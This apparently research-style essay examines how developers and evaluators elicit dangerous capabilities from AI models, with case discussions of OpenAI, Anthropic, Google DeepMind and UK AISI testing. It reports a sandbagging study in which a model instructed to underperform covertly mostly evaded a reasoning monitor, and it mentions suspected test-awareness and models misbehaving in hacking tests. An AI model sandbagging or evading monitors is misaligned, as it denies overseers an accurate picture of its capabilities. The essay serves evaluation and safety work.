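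Another proposal is to test the base model as well, because later training can stop a model from showing an ability without removing it. For example, a chess program rewarded for giving people a close game and penalised for winning would have mediocre results, even though it would need to play very well to lose narrowly to a strong opponent. Testing the version from before that training might give a more accurate picture of its ability.

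The objection is that developers mostly train models to improve the abilities that matter here, such as writing software and carrying out long tasks. Base models do poorly at such work, and better prompts probably wouldn't close the gap. The small base model that Sun and Dredze tested scored at chance on one task until they fine-tuned it. If safety training may have made a model reluctant, evaluators can test a helpful-only version, which lacks the reluctance but keeps the useful training.

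The objection seems right for long tasks, and a low score from a base model on them should not reassure anyone. The case for testing a base model is stronger when the test is about facts, because the model can complete a text that resembles the one it learned from, and different methods often recover different facts. The extra test takes little effort, and any new facts it finds raise the lower bound on what the model knows.

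Probes work better as a warning sign than as a score. If a probe ranks the right answers to dangerous questions much higher than the model's own answers would suggest, the developer has a reason to try harder to elicit them. A probe needs little computing power, but it requires access to hidden states and a set of questions with known answers. It can raise false alarms. It can also miss stored facts, so a probe that finds nothing shouldn't reassure the developer.

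A safety margin is the only option that makes some allowance for facts no method has recovered, but it also causes false alarms. With a margin of 9 points and a threshold of 60%, a developer would have to restrict every model that scored between 51% and 60%, including some that were truly below the threshold.

Because some methods take much more work than others, it makes sense to use them in stages. A developer could begin by testing a helpful-only model with tools and time to reason. If the score is above the threshold, no further elicitation is needed. If it is far below, more work is unlikely to change the conclusion. Only a score in between justifies collecting data and training a version of the model for that one subject.

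### How OpenAI tests its models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model is "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it could help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work without human intervention.

Four tests informed the High rating in biology for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The model refused some questions or gave deliberately incomplete answers, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counted all of these responses as correct.

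| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changed the result on the test of practical knowledge, raising the score from 63.3% (38 of 60 questions) to 90% (54 of 60). OpenAI's method counts the 16 refusals and incomplete answers as correct, which assumes that the model would have got all of those questions right. Leaving them out would give 38 of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. That assumes the model would have done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered.

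OpenAI's adjusted score, which the company describes as a conservative upper bound, allows only for what refusals could be hiding. A question still counts as wrong if the model tried to answer and couldn't recall a fact it had stored. On published protocols, the adjusted score was 8.6 points below the threshold, and some of the studies of factual knowledge found larger shortfalls than that. This made no difference here because OpenAI treated the model as High based on the other three tests.

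An underestimate of the model's capabilities would matter more for the Critical verdict, because OpenAI concluded that the model was below that threshold. For this verdict, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of the model. The table shows three of the tests, all of which used unpublished experimental data.

| Test | Ordinary model | Helpful-only model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
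| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses and their bacterial hosts (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Removing refusals made little difference, and both versions were well short of the thresholds. In the protein test, the model received measurements for about half the mutations and had to predict the rest, so success depended more on analysing data than on recalling facts. A failure of recall is therefore a less likely explanation for these scores than it would be for a low score on a quiz. The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI calls them difficult to set and based them partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Changing a threshold could change the verdict as easily as better elicitation could.

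OpenAI has called its capability scores both an upper and a lower bound. In an update to its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, OpenAI said it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". A month later, in the GPT-6 Astra card, it called its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and said that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer attempts could bring out more. The two statements are compatible if the upper bound applies only to the settings a user can choose. For a safety verdict, "lower bound" is the more accurate description.

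The GPT-6 Astra card also reports an experiment on sandbagging, in which OpenAI instructed the model to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone do harm. The model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

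This experiment measures what the model can do when instructed to, and it isn't evidence that the model sandbags by choice. But it weakens one argument for relying on prompts alone. Redwood had argued that developers could rely on them while models were incapable of targeted sandbagging, as the argument's author believed they were at the time. Testers can no longer assume that the strongest models are incapable of it. They need training that would remove sandbagging, or other evidence that it isn't happening.

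### An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking and High for both biology and chemistry and the ability to improve AI systems, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It was the first model OpenAI had released to reach High in that last category. Its scores on the High biology tests fell slightly. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason to worry about sandbagging, especially as the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. A small fall could have other causes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also found small changes in both directions.

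According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. On a difficult virology test, the version with only the outer filters switched off scored about 61%, compared with roughly 22% for experts. SecureBio excludes refused questions from these scores. OpenAI offered advice on getting the best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

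Excluding refusals matters because refusal rates can change sharply from one model version to another. Earlier models had refused every request in one of SecureBio's tests, even without the outer filters. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them, and after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. A score that counted refusals as failures would have risen sharply and then fallen back within a few weeks, with little or no change in what the model knew.

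SecureBio had 18 days between first getting access and delivering its final report. That is enough time to run existing tests on several versions of a model, but it leaves little time to collect expert examples, fine-tune a version on one dangerous subject, and check whether the training taught the model a new ability or revealed one it already had. So outside testers will tend to rely on prompts and tools unless developers give them access earlier or do the fine-tuning for them.

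### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Greenblatt and colleagues describe how Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 for dangerous-capability tests by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. In early 2025, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from the research group FAR.AI, found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but hadn't clearly defined the term.

More recently, Anthropic has judged some models partly by comparing them with others. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, concluded that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed and released. Such a comparison can be sound even if the tests underestimate both models, but not if the newer model has more hidden knowledge than the older one. It also carries over any mistake in the original assessment, although months of public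 use of the older model provide some independent evidence.

Anthropic has also raised a risk estimate because the evidence had become less certain, which has much the same effect as widening a safety margin. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had behaved badly during hacking tests. Testing by METR, an independent evaluator, supported Anthropic's overall assessment.

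*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to make certain weapons. A pass-or-fail threshold doesn't allow for that answer. If a developer can't tell whether a model exceeds the threshold, the cautious course is to assume it does.

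The same article describes a safeguard that could have misled outside testers. When Anthropic first released Claude Fable 5, it made the model less effective on requests about building highly capable AI, by altering the prompt, steering the model or using a small amount of fine-tuning. It did not tell users when this happened. Anyone testing the public model on AI research would have measured the weakened version, with no way of knowing it. Anthropic mentioned the practice in its system card and has since changed it. Outside testers need to know about any such safeguard and, preferably, have access to a version without it.

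Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels for misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, for hacking, for harmful manipulation and for AI research. Version 3.1 added lower "tracked" levels to give an earlier warning. A model that reaches a tracked level triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards before it reaches a critical one.

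A tracked level works partly as a safety margin. In the invented example, a developer with a tracked level at 50% and a critical level at 60% would have looked more closely at the model that scored 52%. The closer look helps only if it uses stronger elicitation than the original test, because running the same test again would give the same underestimate.

Google DeepMind's published tests have also covered more kinds of risk over time. FAR.AI found that the published results for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers the framework's four risk areas and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. A wider range of tests can reveal abilities nobody had looked for, but it doesn't correct an underestimate in any one test.

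### Public and industry guidance

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers and treats underestimation as a central problem. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that without careful elicitation, testers may significantly underestimate what models can do and what skilled or malicious users can do with them. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training would have.

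The techniques it describes are better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, software that guides a model through a task step by step, and groups of models that criticise one another's work. The list is not exhaustive and leaves out fine-tuning, which the institute's researchers did use in their study of sandbagging. There, training on one transcript worked better than changing the prompt. That result is a good reason to add fine-tuning to the list, at least for tests where the institute has enough access to the model.

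The protocol's main contribution is a checklist for running elicitation experiments. Researchers choose a baseline, run a small pilot, keep test questions out of the material they use to develop their methods, and report failures as well as successes. AISI also matches elicitation to the technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources of the people it is meant to represent. This applies the human-bounding approach and gives testers a good reason to leave out some methods. A model that only novices could misuse doesn't need the same test as one that a well-funded group could obtain and retrain.

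Industry guidance supports the same principle but is less specific. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation among the things that make an assessment valid, along with consistent procedures, suitable baselines and an analysis of statistical uncertainty. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model for developers to follow, includes qualified teams and adequate resources in its section on evaluation standards. Testers with too little time or computing power will usually cut elicitation first, and readers can't tell from the score that they did.

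### Is fine-tuning for specific dangers still rare?

In 2025, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* criticized developers for not testing versions fine-tuned for particular dangerous tasks. Its author, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and found limited evidence that it was keeping the commitment. A commenter who had helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022 was surprised that such fine-tuning was "still not the norm" almost three years later. At the time, colleagues had assured them that it would come eventually and that weaker methods would do until then.

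OpenAI answered part of the complaint in August 2025 with its worst-case study of an open-weight model, which included this kind of training. For models whose weights it keeps private, the complaint still looks fair. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says that it tried various methods, including prompting and software that guides the model through tasks, and that further fine-tuning could bring out more capability. The helpful-only version it used in the Critical biology tests removes refusals, but this isn't the same as training a model to excel at the tasks in those tests.

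There is some reason to treat open-weight and private models differently. Outsiders can retrain an open-weight model but not a private one, so the worst case is less likely for a private model. This reason is weaker if someone could steal the weights, if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, or if the model itself might underperform in tests.

Fine-tuning also wouldn't change every verdict. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the highest threshold for hacking, and OpenAI treated it as High in biology. But fine-tuning could have overturned OpenAI's verdicts that the model fell short of Critical in biology and of High in the ability to improve AI systems. Training versions of the model to test these verdicts would be expensive, and the one trained for biology would be dangerous to store, but both verdicts depend on the model being unable to do more.
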